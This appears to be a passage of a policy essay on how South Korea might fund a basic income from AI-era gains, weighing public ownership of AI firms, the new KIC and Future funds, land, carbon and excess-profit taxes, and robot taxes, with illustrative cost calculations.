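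Lee's opponents attacked the idea immediately, and some called it socialist. The argument resumed during the presidential campaign in May 2025, when Lee presented a fund nicknamed "K-Nvidia" as one way to pay for his basic society. The Asia Business Daily's *"Populism" vs. "K-Nvidia Funding"* quotes him as saying that if public money helps companies grow, part of the profits can pay for welfare. The conservative candidate, Kim Moon-soo, replied that he did not understand what a basic society was. Kim Yong-tae, the interim leader of Kim Moon-soo's party, asked who would repay the debt and suggested it would be today's young people.

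Kim Yong-tae's question is a good one if the state borrows to buy the shares. The state would profit if the shares earned more than the interest on the debt, but taxpayers would have to cover any loss. His criticism applies less to a fund built from assets the state already owns or from unexpected tax revenue.

Whether the charge of socialism is fair depends on how the public gets its 30%. Seizing shares in a successful company would discourage people from founding new ones. Lee seems to have meant that the state would invest early, as a venture capitalist does. But an early investor's percentage usually shrinks as the company issues new shares to raise money. If a state fund buys 30% of a startup, and new investors then get 20% in each of three later funding rounds, the fund ends up with about 15% unless it buys more shares. Most startups also fail, so the fund would have to back many of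 them to have much chance of owning part of the next Nvidia.

### The funds South Korea is building

Since taking office, Lee's government has created or planned three large funds. None of them is designed to pay a dividend to citizens.

The oldest is the National Growth Fund, also called the Public Growth Fund in English, which combines 150 trillion won of state and private money. The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026) reports that it started in late 2025 and will support AI, batteries, biotechnology and other projects over five years. By November it had provided more than 8 trillion won to AI-related firms. The government planned to lend about a third of the total at low interest, which helps companies but does not make the public a shareholder.

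The government announced the sovereign wealth fund in July 2026. It would put 20 trillion won into the Korea Investment Corporation (KIC), which invests part of the country's foreign reserves abroad. *Korea to launch $13.9 bil. sovereign wealth fund for strategic industries* (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026) reports that the fund would buy shares in industries such as AI, chips, robotics and defence, and hold them with no fixed end date. It would vote at shareholder meetings and help protect Korean companies from hostile takeovers.

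About 16 trillion won of the fund's capital would be shares the state already holds in its own banks, such as the Korea Development Bank. Another 4 trillion won would be shares people gave it to pay inheritance and gift taxes. Moving these shares into a new fund would not make the public richer. If the state banks' dividends now go into the budget, the government would lose that revenue by paying them to citizens.

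The fund would also start slowly. Min Kyung-seol, a deputy finance minister, said in August that it might invest between 600 billion and 1 trillion won in 2027, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ. It would look for companies past the startup stage and buy stakes from earlier investors who want to sell. Min said it had no plan to invest directly in Samsung Electronics or SK hynix, the two chipmakers that have gained most from the AI boom. Lee visited SK hynix first after winning his party's nomination, as Kim Yunho (2025) notes in *How to Make the 'Basic Society' Bet Successful*.

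The KIC fund still needs a change in the law. In late November, Edaily's *Passage of KIC Strategic Account Bill This Year in Doubt* (2026) said it was unclear whether the National Assembly would approve the bill by the end of the year. The article also questioned whether KIC, which has always invested abroad, has the expertise to pick Korean companies.

The Future Fund is much bigger and almost certain to go ahead. The Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December after the parties agreed to create the fund. The fund should start with 201.5 trillion won, mostly tax revenue from the chip boom, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). Jun (2026), in *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*, reports that the fund will support young people, new industries, regional development and education. Most of these uses would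 spend the fund's money, so it may shrink over time, whereas Norway's fund is meant to last for ever.

The table shows what different amounts would pay out if the state invested them permanently and divided 3% a year among 52 million people. The calculation is again illustrative, since the government has not proposed using either Korean fund this way.

| Fund | Size (trillion won) | Per person per year (won) | Per person per month (won) |
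|---|---|---|---|
| Planned KIC fund | 20 | 11,500 | 1,000 |
| Future Fund | 201.5 | 116,000 | 9,700 |
| 30% of a 1,000-trillion-won company | 300 | 173,000 | 14,400 |
| Fund large enough for the rural pilot's payment | 3,120 | 1,800,000 | 150,000 |

South Korea already has something closer to Hassabis's idea of pension funds buying into AI companies. The National Pension Service owns more than 5% of both Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, and holds many foreign shares. When these shares rise in value, the pension system can pay promised benefits for longer. But pensions depend on contributions, so a woman who spent her life caring for relatives without pay may receive little or no pension.

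### What AI companies have proposed

American AI companies began promoting public ownership shortly before the meeting in Seoul. On 6 April 2026, three weeks earlier, OpenAI published a policy document recommending a "Public Wealth Fund" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). The fund would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it would hold long-term assets in AI companies and the wider economy.

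Noema's *OpenAI Proposes a 'Social Contract' for the Intelligence Age* argues that if machines produce more of the wealth and workers produce less, most of the gains will go to those who "own the robots", so more people need to be owners. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that a simple dividend "is not going to feel good", and Quartz reports that he wants society to have "an ownership share in whatever AI creates".

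OpenAI has since discussed giving the US government some of its own shares. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that it offered between 1% and 5%. Altman has suggested that the other leading AI companies give 5% too, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Mariella Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). Anthropic was staying out of the plan in June, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

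President Donald Trump likes the general idea, saying that making Americans partners in the AI revolution would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the big AI companies. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans such shares.

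A 5% stake in OpenAI would pay people little. The company was worth about $850 billion in June, so the stake would have been worth $42.5 billion, or around $125 per American. A 3% payout would give each of them less than $4 a year. Sanders's plan would pay much more, roughly $600 each a year at the same 3% rate, because he values the government's stake at $7 trillion.

In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, the blogger Cameron (2026) objects that AI companies are very different from the oil industries behind the funds in Norway and Alaska. The difference matters because the oil already belonged to the public and would have stayed in the ground if the companies had left. An AI company can move its research elsewhere or never start it. The state therefore has a weaker claim on AI companies, though it does have one if public money paid for their research, chips or electricity.

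None of these American plans would give Koreans anything. A Korean fund would have to buy shares in Google or OpenAI like any other investor. Buying them may still be worthwhile, because South Korea cannot easily tax the worldwide profits of an American company, but it can own part of one. If AI replaces Korean translators and the profits go to California, shares in the company that made the AI would bring some of the money back. Hassabis's suggestion that every country should have a sovereign wealth fund for this purpose makes more sense for South Korea than for the United States.

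Such shares also work as insurance. If AI destroys few jobs and earns modest profits, a fund pays little, but people need it less. If AI replaces much human labour, AI companies' profits should soar, and the dividend would rise as wages fell. A tax on profits would provide the same insurance without the state having to buy shares, but it would cover only profits that South Korea can tax.

The planned KIC fund would provide much less of this protection, because it would invest mainly in strategic Korean industries. A slump in Korean technology would hurt jobs, tax revenue and the fund at the same time. Norway's fund avoids this problem by investing only abroad.

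### When the regulator is a shareholder

The strongest objection to public ownership concerns power. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) argues that Sanders's plan would give the government both control over AI companies and a reason never to let them fail. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the related problem of regulation. If safety officials wanted to delay a model for six months, and the delay would cut every citizen's dividend by a third, voters might well side with the company.

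A company could want that. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. On this view, OpenAI's 5% would be mainly a payment for that insurance.

The best reply is to copy Norway, whose fund holds small stakes in thousands of companies and cannot own more than 10% of the votes in most of them. The fund would lose little if one AI company had to delay a model, and it has no say over Norway's regulators. The news site gentic.news interprets Hassabis's April remarks as a call for similarly passive investment, which would leave the companies in charge of their technology. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend public stakes more boldly in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, arguing that critics overlook the stakes' "civic dividends".

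This reply is harder for Lee's government to use, because a 30% stake is big enough to influence a company and the KIC fund's planners want it to be an active shareholder. As a safeguard, KIC's board would make the investment decisions and the government would set only the general direction. It is less clear that the board could refuse a president who wanted to rescue a famous company.

### Which reading fits best

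Public ownership fits the evidence best. It is the only one of the three ideas that Hassabis is known to have suggested, and he did so less than three weeks before the meeting. It also suits the wording in most English accounts, and Lee would have welcomed the idea.

The evidence is still weak. Kim's sentence linked capital markets to the way the state provides services, which shares would do only indirectly. Private finance would fit the sentence better, and Hassabis had also mentioned "providing infrastructure" in April, though not investors. If Hassabis said "market principles", as one translation has it, the obvious meaning is competition. Kim, who soon proposed a citizens' dividend himself, could also have chosen the words.

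Research from Hassabis's company doesn't settle the question. In July, two of its economists, Jacobs and Imas (2026), evaluated eleven policies in an essay called *Economic Policy for AGI*. A Google DeepMind paper with the same title used AI agents to compare 24 policies. The paper recommends a negative income tax, with help for particular industries, as the safest place to start. That combination would require neither vouchers nor a state fund.

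Public ownership is therefore a more likely reading than either competition or private finance, but perhaps no more likely than the two combined. Hassabis may also have had no particular mechanism in mind and meant only that the state should provide services without giving up on markets.

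## What it would cost and who would pay

The returns on South Korea's planned public funds would pay for only a tiny basic income, so most of the money would have to come from taxes. The yearly bill is easy to work out:

annual cost = monthly payment × 12 × 52 million people

The table compares four payments with the 2027 budget, which is 825 trillion won according to Oh Jung Eun's *2027 budget of KRW 825T approved* (2026). The last column uses the forecast in Lee Hee-kyung's *Fiscal Deficit Shrinks but Worsens Again from 2028* (2026) of 584.4 trillion won in national taxes for 2027.

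| Monthly payment (won) | Where the amount comes from | Cost (trillion won a year) | Share of budget | Share of national taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,800 | Starting amount in Lee's 2022 pledge | 13 | 2% | 2% |
| 150,000 | Rural pilot | 94 | 11% | 16% |
| 300,000 | A first stage that some researchers propose | 187 | 23% | 32% |
| 875,000 | Livelihood benefit for one person in 2027 | 546 | 66% | 93% |

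South Korea could easily afford the first payment, and could afford the second with a large tax rise. Only the last would be enough to live on, but it would take nearly all national tax revenue and leave almost nothing for schools or the army.

These shares are also based on an exceptional year. National tax revenue was 373.9 trillion won in 2025, according to Lee Hyo-jung's *Excess Revenue of 50 Trillion Won or More* (2026). A payment of 300,000 won would have taken half of that.

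Hong Nam-ki, the finance minister in 2020, opposed a basic income partly because of its cost. Kim Hyunjung's *Hong Nam-ki* quotes his estimate that giving everyone 300,000 won a month would cost 200 trillion won a year, which is 187 trillion rounded up. He thought it more effective to give people in real need between 600,000 and 2 million won. With 187 trillion won, the state could pay 1 million won a month to 15.6 million people, or 30% of the population, so Hong's argument is strong as long as fewer than about a third of people need help.

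### Gross and net cost

All these figures are gross costs, the total the state would pay out. Many people would return some or all of their payment in higher taxes, so supporters of basic income prefer to use the net cost, which is the amount that moves from people who lose overall to people who gain.

Suppose a country has three residents. Each gets 300,000 won a month, and a 10% tax on earnings pays for it.

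| Resident | Earnings (won) | Payment (won) | Tax (won) | Overall change (won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0 | 300,000 | 0 | +300,000 |
| Cleaner | 2,000,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | +100,000 |
| Dentist | 7,000,000 | 300,000 | 700,000 | −400,000 |

The gross cost is 900,000 won, but the net cost is 400,000 won, the amount the dentist loses and the other two together gain.

A basic income with a gross cost of 187 trillion won a year would redistribute money among households, whereas spending that much on warships would use up steel and labour. Opponents who quote only the gross cost obscure this difference. The gross cost still matters because it determines the tax rate on extra earnings. At a rate of 10%, the dentist would lose a tenth of what she earns from an extra patient, and the cleaner would lose a tenth of what he earns from an extra shift. If South Korean households had 1,500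 trillion won of taxable income, a monthly payment of 300,000 won would need an extra tax of about 12.5% on all of it. The rate would have to be higher if people worked less or hid some of their income.

The state could also save money by ending benefits that a basic income replaces. Hong put spending on jobs and welfare at about 180 trillion won in 2020, and said there was no agreement on whether to keep the existing system or design a new one. Much of that money pays for programmes such as pensions, which people have often contributed to for decades. Someone who swapped a livelihood benefit of 875,000 won for a basic income of 300,000 won would be much poorer. A modest basic income could therefore replace very little of the existing spending.

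South Korea has some room to raise taxes. In 2023, taxes and social contributions came to about 29% of its GDP, compared with an average of about 34% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Closing that gap would raise around 130 trillion won a year, based on the size of the economy in 2025, which is enough to extend the rural payment to everyone. But the population is ageing fast, and pensions and health care will need much of the same money.

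### A tax on land and a tax on carbon

In 2022 Lee proposed to pay for his basic income with a land tax of about 50 trillion won a year and a carbon tax of about 64 trillion, according to The Asia Business Daily. If the taxes raised that much every year, they would cover about 183,000 won a month for everyone. That is more than the rural pilot pays, but only 61% of a monthly payment of 300,000 won.

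Lee also defended the two taxes on principle. In a passage of his pledge quoted by Yang, he says they would make the people "the actual owner of the commons". Nobody made the land or the atmosphere, so on this view anyone who takes more than an equal share owes rent to everyone else.

Many economists like land taxes for the more practical reason that they don't reduce the amount of land, whereas a tax on wages may lead people to work less.

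If a 1% annual tax on land value raised 50 trillion won, dividing the money equally would give each person about 960,000 won a year. A family of four would receive 3.85 million won, so it would gain if its land was worth less than 385 million won. A widow who lives alone on land worth 600 million won would pay 6 million and get back less than 1 million, and she may have no income except a pension. The state could let her postpone the tax until she sells the house or dies.

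The land tax would also hurt people who bought recently. Buyers will pay less for land that is taxed every year, so prices would fall when the law passed, or even before. A couple who had just borrowed heavily to buy a flat could owe more than it was worth. A government could phase the tax in over ten years or so, but the tax would then raise far less than 50 trillion won a year in the first few years.

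Carbon taxes are a less reliable source because people can avoid them by cutting emissions. South Korea emits about 690 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, so raising 64 trillion won would take a tax of about 93,000 won ($70) a tonne. The government aims to cut emissions to at least 53% below their 2018 level by 2035. If it succeeds, the same rate would raise roughly half as much, and the government would have to reduce the basic income or find other funding.

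The conservative People Power Party argued that the two taxes would stifle business and add to the tax burden. The objection is partly valid for heavy industry. Making a tonne of steel with coal releases about two tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the tax would add about 185,000 won to the cost of each tonne of steel, while a foreign steelmaker might pay nothing. Lee began to back away before the election, saying in November 2021 that he would not introduce the land tax if the public opposed it.

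### Excess profits

By 2026 the debate had moved to the profits South Korea's chipmakers were making from the AI boom. People in this debate often confuse excess profits with extra tax revenue. Excess profits belong to the companies and their shareholders, and the state can take a larger share of them only by changing the law. Extra tax revenue is the money the state already receives from those profits at current tax rates. The top corporate tax rate is 25%, so if a chipmaker earns another 100 trillion won, the government receives about 25 trillion.

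The "Universal Citizen Dividend" that Kim Yong-beom floated in May was a plan to share excess profits. One of its critics, KAIST emeritus professor Lee Byung-tae, also works for the president, as vice-chair of a committee on regulation. Newspim's *Citizens' Dividend Is a Product of a Feudal View of Companies* (2026) reports his view that the dividend would violate the market and the rights of shareholders. This is a reasonable objection to ordering a company to hand over its profits, but a much weaker one to a tax, since shareholders know that governments tax profits and sometimes raise the rate.

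At a press conference on 8 June, President Lee was cautious about sharing excess corporate profits. Yi (2026), in *President urges prudent approach on sharing excess corporate gains*, reports his concern that pressure to redistribute could drive out foreign investment. According to Herald Business, he also compared returning operating profits to raising corporate tax. Pressian's *President Lee on Distributing AI 'Excess Profits'* (2026) reports him saying that the question could not be ignored but needed international discussion, because companies might all leave if South Korea acted first and alone.

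Two days later The Economist published an interview in which Lee sounded much keener. Herald Business' *Lee says odds of his own imprisonment or impeachment are 'pretty high'* quotes him as saying that ordinary citizens should receive "a portion of excess profits" and that this needed "new mechanisms such as a basic income grant". In another Herald Business report, he reasons that industries with enormous excess profits may require a fresh look at taxes and distribution, and that a basic income would help consumers keep spending.

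The presidential office quickly said that Lee had meant a task the country might face someday, not any particular company. Financial News likewise reads the interview as saying that the idea is premature but worth considering for the long term. On this reading, his two statements are compatible, because he would like to share excess profits but only once other countries do the same. He named a source of money to The Economist, which he is not known to have done with Hassabis.

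His prime minister, Kim Min-seok, raised the idea next. At a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China, on 24 June, he said that combining the wealth from AI with a basic income was "one idea we are considering". Financial News' *Prime Minister Kim Says He Is Considering Linking AI-Generated Wealth to Basic Income* (2026) also reports that he offered to run experiments and share the results with other countries. South Korea had a different prime minister within three weeks, but Kim now leads the ruling Democratic Party, as Cho Jung-hoon's *825-Trillion-Won Budget Meets Its Deadline* (2026) mentions, so he may still be able to push for those experiments.

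Na Byung-ju (2026), in *Young People Divided on Sharing AI Profits*, found that some younger voters thought sharing profits would reduce inequality, while others feared that companies would invest less and hire fewer young people.

### How an excess profits tax would work

To tax excess profits, a government first has to define a normal return. Suppose a chipmaker has invested 200 trillion won and the government sets the normal return at 10% a year. If the chipmaker makes 100 trillion won in a year, the first 20 trillion is normal profit and the other 80 trillion is excess. An extra 10% tax on the excess would raise 8 trillion won, which is about 12,800 won a month for each South Korean.

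In theory, such a tax does little harm to investment, because a company that would build a factory for a 10% return will still build it if the state takes part of anything above that. But companies need good years to make up for bad ones. SK hynix, for example, had an operating loss of more than 7 trillion won in 2023. If the state taxes the excess in boom years but ignores the losses in between, the average return may fall below normal, and the next factory may not be worth building. A well-designed tax would let companies deduct past losses first.

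Lee's worry that companies would leave is partly right. Samsung can't move a working chip factory out of Pyeongtaek, so a tax on profits from existing factories would be hard to escape. But Samsung can choose where to build its next factory, and it is already building in Texas. South Korea could therefore raise a good deal of money for a few years and lose investment later. A tax agreement between the main chipmaking countries would prevent this, but South Korea, Taiwan and the United States compete for the same factories and have little reason to sign one soon.

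### Where the extra tax revenue went

The government made faster decisions about the extra tax revenue. On the day the prime minister spoke in Dalian, Kim Yong-beom told a forum in Seoul that the country had to balance investment, saving and welfare, iNews24 reported. On 9 July the government announced that it would not spend the money on short-term economic stimulus, according to Edaily's *Future Fund to Ease Polarisation and Secure Growth* (2026).

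Lee explained the choice on 13 July. Choi reports that he called the money a precious resource for the "golden time" in which countries compete for leadership in AI. He wanted to invest it to raise growth and then return the gains to everyone. A basic income would have given people the money first and let them decide how to use it. Lee's plan might work better if the investments are good, but a family short of money now would have to wait for them to pay off.

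Most of the new Future Fund is tax revenue above its ten-year trend (Lee Hee-kyung, *Future Fund of More than 150 Trillion Won*, 2026). The government expected this excess to be 158.5 trillion won in 2027. It also found that its 2026 revenue would be 63.2 trillion won more than budgeted.

On 30 September ministers said they would use that 63.2 trillion won to reduce inequality through housing, jobs and loans for people on low incomes, according to NewsTomato's *Government to Use 63.2 Trillion Won of Excess Revenue Strategically* (2026). But the final budget seems to spend a fairly small part of the money this way. Oh Jung Eun reports that the three areas receive a combined 2.9 trillion won. Lim Yong-woo (2026), in *Future Fund Sets Sail with 201.5 Trillion Won*, reports that up to 40.4 trillion won of the excess revenue could go into the Future Fund instead, while local governments get 10.8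 trillion and the state borrows 5 trillion less. Housing should also get 5 trillion won from the fund's reserves.

The fund will spend about 39 trillion won in 2027 and keep 129.2 trillion in reserve. The People Power Party would have preferred to pay off government debt, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). Yeo Dong-jun's *Reservoir Built on Debt or Seed Money for the Future* (2026) reports that some public finance scholars agree and call the fund a reservoir built on debt. The government is still borrowing, so it could have borrowed less instead of putting money in the reserve. Saving makes sense only if the fund earns more than the interest on that debt, or if having cash ready in a crisis is worth the difference.

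A small part of the chip money was already meant for a program called a basic income. Lim Yong-woo and Lee Kang (2026), in *Future Fund Spends 1.6 Trillion Won More on Cash Support than on AI*, found that the government's September proposal included 1.17 trillion won for the rural pilot, about five times the pilot's 2026 budget. The pilot would grow from 17 counties to 35 and cover about 1.3 million people, with the national government paying half the cost instead of 40% and local governments paying the other half. Extending the pilot to the whole country would cost 40 times as much.

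Kim Woo-cheol, a tax professor at the University of Seoul, said that the rural payment was an ordinary income subsidy and had little to do with preparing for the future. He would rather spend the money on education and training for the AI era. Seven schemes that support people directly, including the rural payment, were to receive 7.04 trillion won, compared with 5.41 trillion for AI. The Assembly then moved some of these schemes, such as the child allowance, from the fund to the ordinary budget.

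### Why chip profits are an unstable base

A permanent payment needs a lasting source of money, but chip profits rise and fall sharply. When demand for chips grows, every manufacturer builds factories, which take years to finish. The new factories often start producing at about the same time, and prices collapse.

South Korea's corporate tax revenue fell from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024. Samsung Electronics paid no corporate tax in 2024 because it had made an operating loss the year before. If the government had introduced a basic income in 2022 that used all of that year's corporate tax revenue, it would have had to cut the payment by 40% or borrow 41 trillion won in 2024.

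The Assembly's budget office expects a similar pattern again, with large above-trend revenue in 2027 and 2028 but none in 2029 or 2030, according to Lim Yong-woo. The fund could therefore lose its main source of new money after two years. Tax revenue wouldn't necessarily have to collapse for this to happen, because two boom years also raise the ten-year trend. A review for the Assembly's finance committee also warned in October that the fund was vulnerable to swings in revenue. Forecasts of chip profits are often badly wrong, so the boom could end sooner or last much longer.

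The Future Fund's 201.5 trillion won would last about two years and two months if it paid everyone 150,000 won a month. If the money were kept invested permanently, it would pay each person less than 10,000 won a month.

The state could also spread the money over the cycle. Suppose above-trend revenue is 160 trillion won in each of two years and zero in the next three. The state could pay out 64 trillion won in each of the five years, or about 100,000 won per person a month. But ministers would have to save most of the money during the boom, despite pressure from lobbies to spend it, and the payment would still end after the fifth year unless there was another boom.

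Another option is to let the payment vary, as Alaska does. People would then treat it as a bonus and would not quit a job or sign a lease because of it. That is a sensible way to share a windfall, but it would be poor protection for someone who had lost her job to AI.

AI runs on chips, so chip profits may rise as AI takes more jobs, but they also depend on chips being scarce. If Chinese manufacturers learn to make equally good memory chips, or AI models come to need fewer of them, prices could fall while AI goes on replacing translators, leaving South Korea with the unemployment but without the chip revenue. A tax on land would be a more dependable source, and so would a broad tax on income or spending, although voters would feel those taxes far more than they feel a tax on Samsung.

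### Who is owed a share of the gains from robots

According to Kim Yong-beom, Hassabis also said that some of the gains from robots should go to workers. A worker who loses her job to a robot can claim a share because her past work helped build the company. A basic income instead goes to people because they are members of society.

In January 2026, Hyundai Motor unveiled a production version of Atlas, its humanoid robot, at the CES technology show in Las Vegas. On 22 January, its union wrote in a newsletter that no robot could enter a factory without an agreement between workers and management, according to The Asia Business Daily. A week later, Lee replied that he doubted the union truly meant to keep the robots out and thought it was bargaining.

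If he was right about the union, the dispute was over who should share in the savings. Suppose robots take over the work of 100 people at a plant and save Hyundai 5 billion won a year. If the money went to those 100 workers, each would get 50 million won a year, enough to live on. If it were divided among the whole population, each person would get less than 100 won a year.

Paying the workers also makes it easier to introduce the robots, because a union that can delay the robots has a strong reason to stop doing so if its members gain. Lee's basic society offers a welder in Ulsan only what it offers everyone else, so she has little reason to drop her opposition.

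But a deal between Hyundai and its union would leave out most of the people who lose out. Hyundai might dismiss no one and instead replace older workers with robots as they retire. The losers would then be the young people it would have hired ten years later, who have no past work at Hyundai on which to base a claim. A parts supplier may also lose orders, and a restaurant by the factory gate may lose customers, but neither the supplier's employees nor the restaurant takes part in the negotiations.

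Basing the claim on past work also makes what people receive depend on luck. A welder at a profitable carmaker could receive a generous settlement, while a cashier who lost her job to the same technology at a struggling supermarket got nothing. If the claim were based on membership, they would be treated equally. The robots also depend on publicly funded research, roads and schools, which Hyundai's workers didn't provide, so other people have some claim on the gains too.

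A government could recognise both claims. It could require companies that replace workers to give them several years of partial pay, as compensation for skills that have lost their value, and use ordinary taxes to pay everyone a smaller amount. Lee seems to lean towards the claim based on membership, but not only through cash. In his reply to the union, he also wanted as many people as possible to have the chance to take part in production.

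### Robot taxes

A robot tax could be a charge on buying or using machines that replace workers. A government can get much the same effect by cutting a tax break for buying them. In 2017 South Korea announced a cut of up to two percentage points in its tax credit for investment in automation. Newspapers called it the world's first robot tax, though buying robots still lowered a company's tax bill.

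In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, the economists Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning calculate how high a tax on robots should be. In their model, robots make the economy richer but lower some workers' wages. Ideally, a government would let companies buy as many robots as they like and compensate the workers who lose out. But it can't target that compensation perfectly, because the tax office sees only how much people earn, not whether robots are the reason. A small tax on robots helps by slowing their spread, which supports those workers' wages. Using American evidence on how robots affect wages, Costinot and Werning put the best rate at between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value.

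A robot tax would raise very little. If an Atlas robot cost 200 million won, the top rate would bring in 7.4 million won. To pay everyone 150,000 won a month, the state would have to tax robots worth about 2,500 trillion won every year, nearly as much as the whole South Korean economy produces. A robot tax can't fund a basic income, though it can slow automation a little or pay for retraining at one company.

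Most economists object that a robot tax discourages the investment that makes a country richer. If Hyundai builds cars with fewer robots than its Chinese competitors, it may lose sales, and its workers could lose their jobs anyway. South Korea also has a shrinking workforce and more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country, so it has more to lose than most countries. The objection is weaker for a temporary tax. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles find in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* that it is best to tax robots only until the workers who are too old to change occupation have retired.

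Officials would also struggle to define a robot. A humanoid on an assembly line clearly counts, but washing machines and spreadsheets replace labour too. Much of the damage to young Koreans' jobs so far has been in offices, where the work is done instead by software that companies rent monthly from American firms. A tax on machines would miss that software, but a tax on profits would at least cover what a South Korean employer gained by replacing its junior staff with AI.
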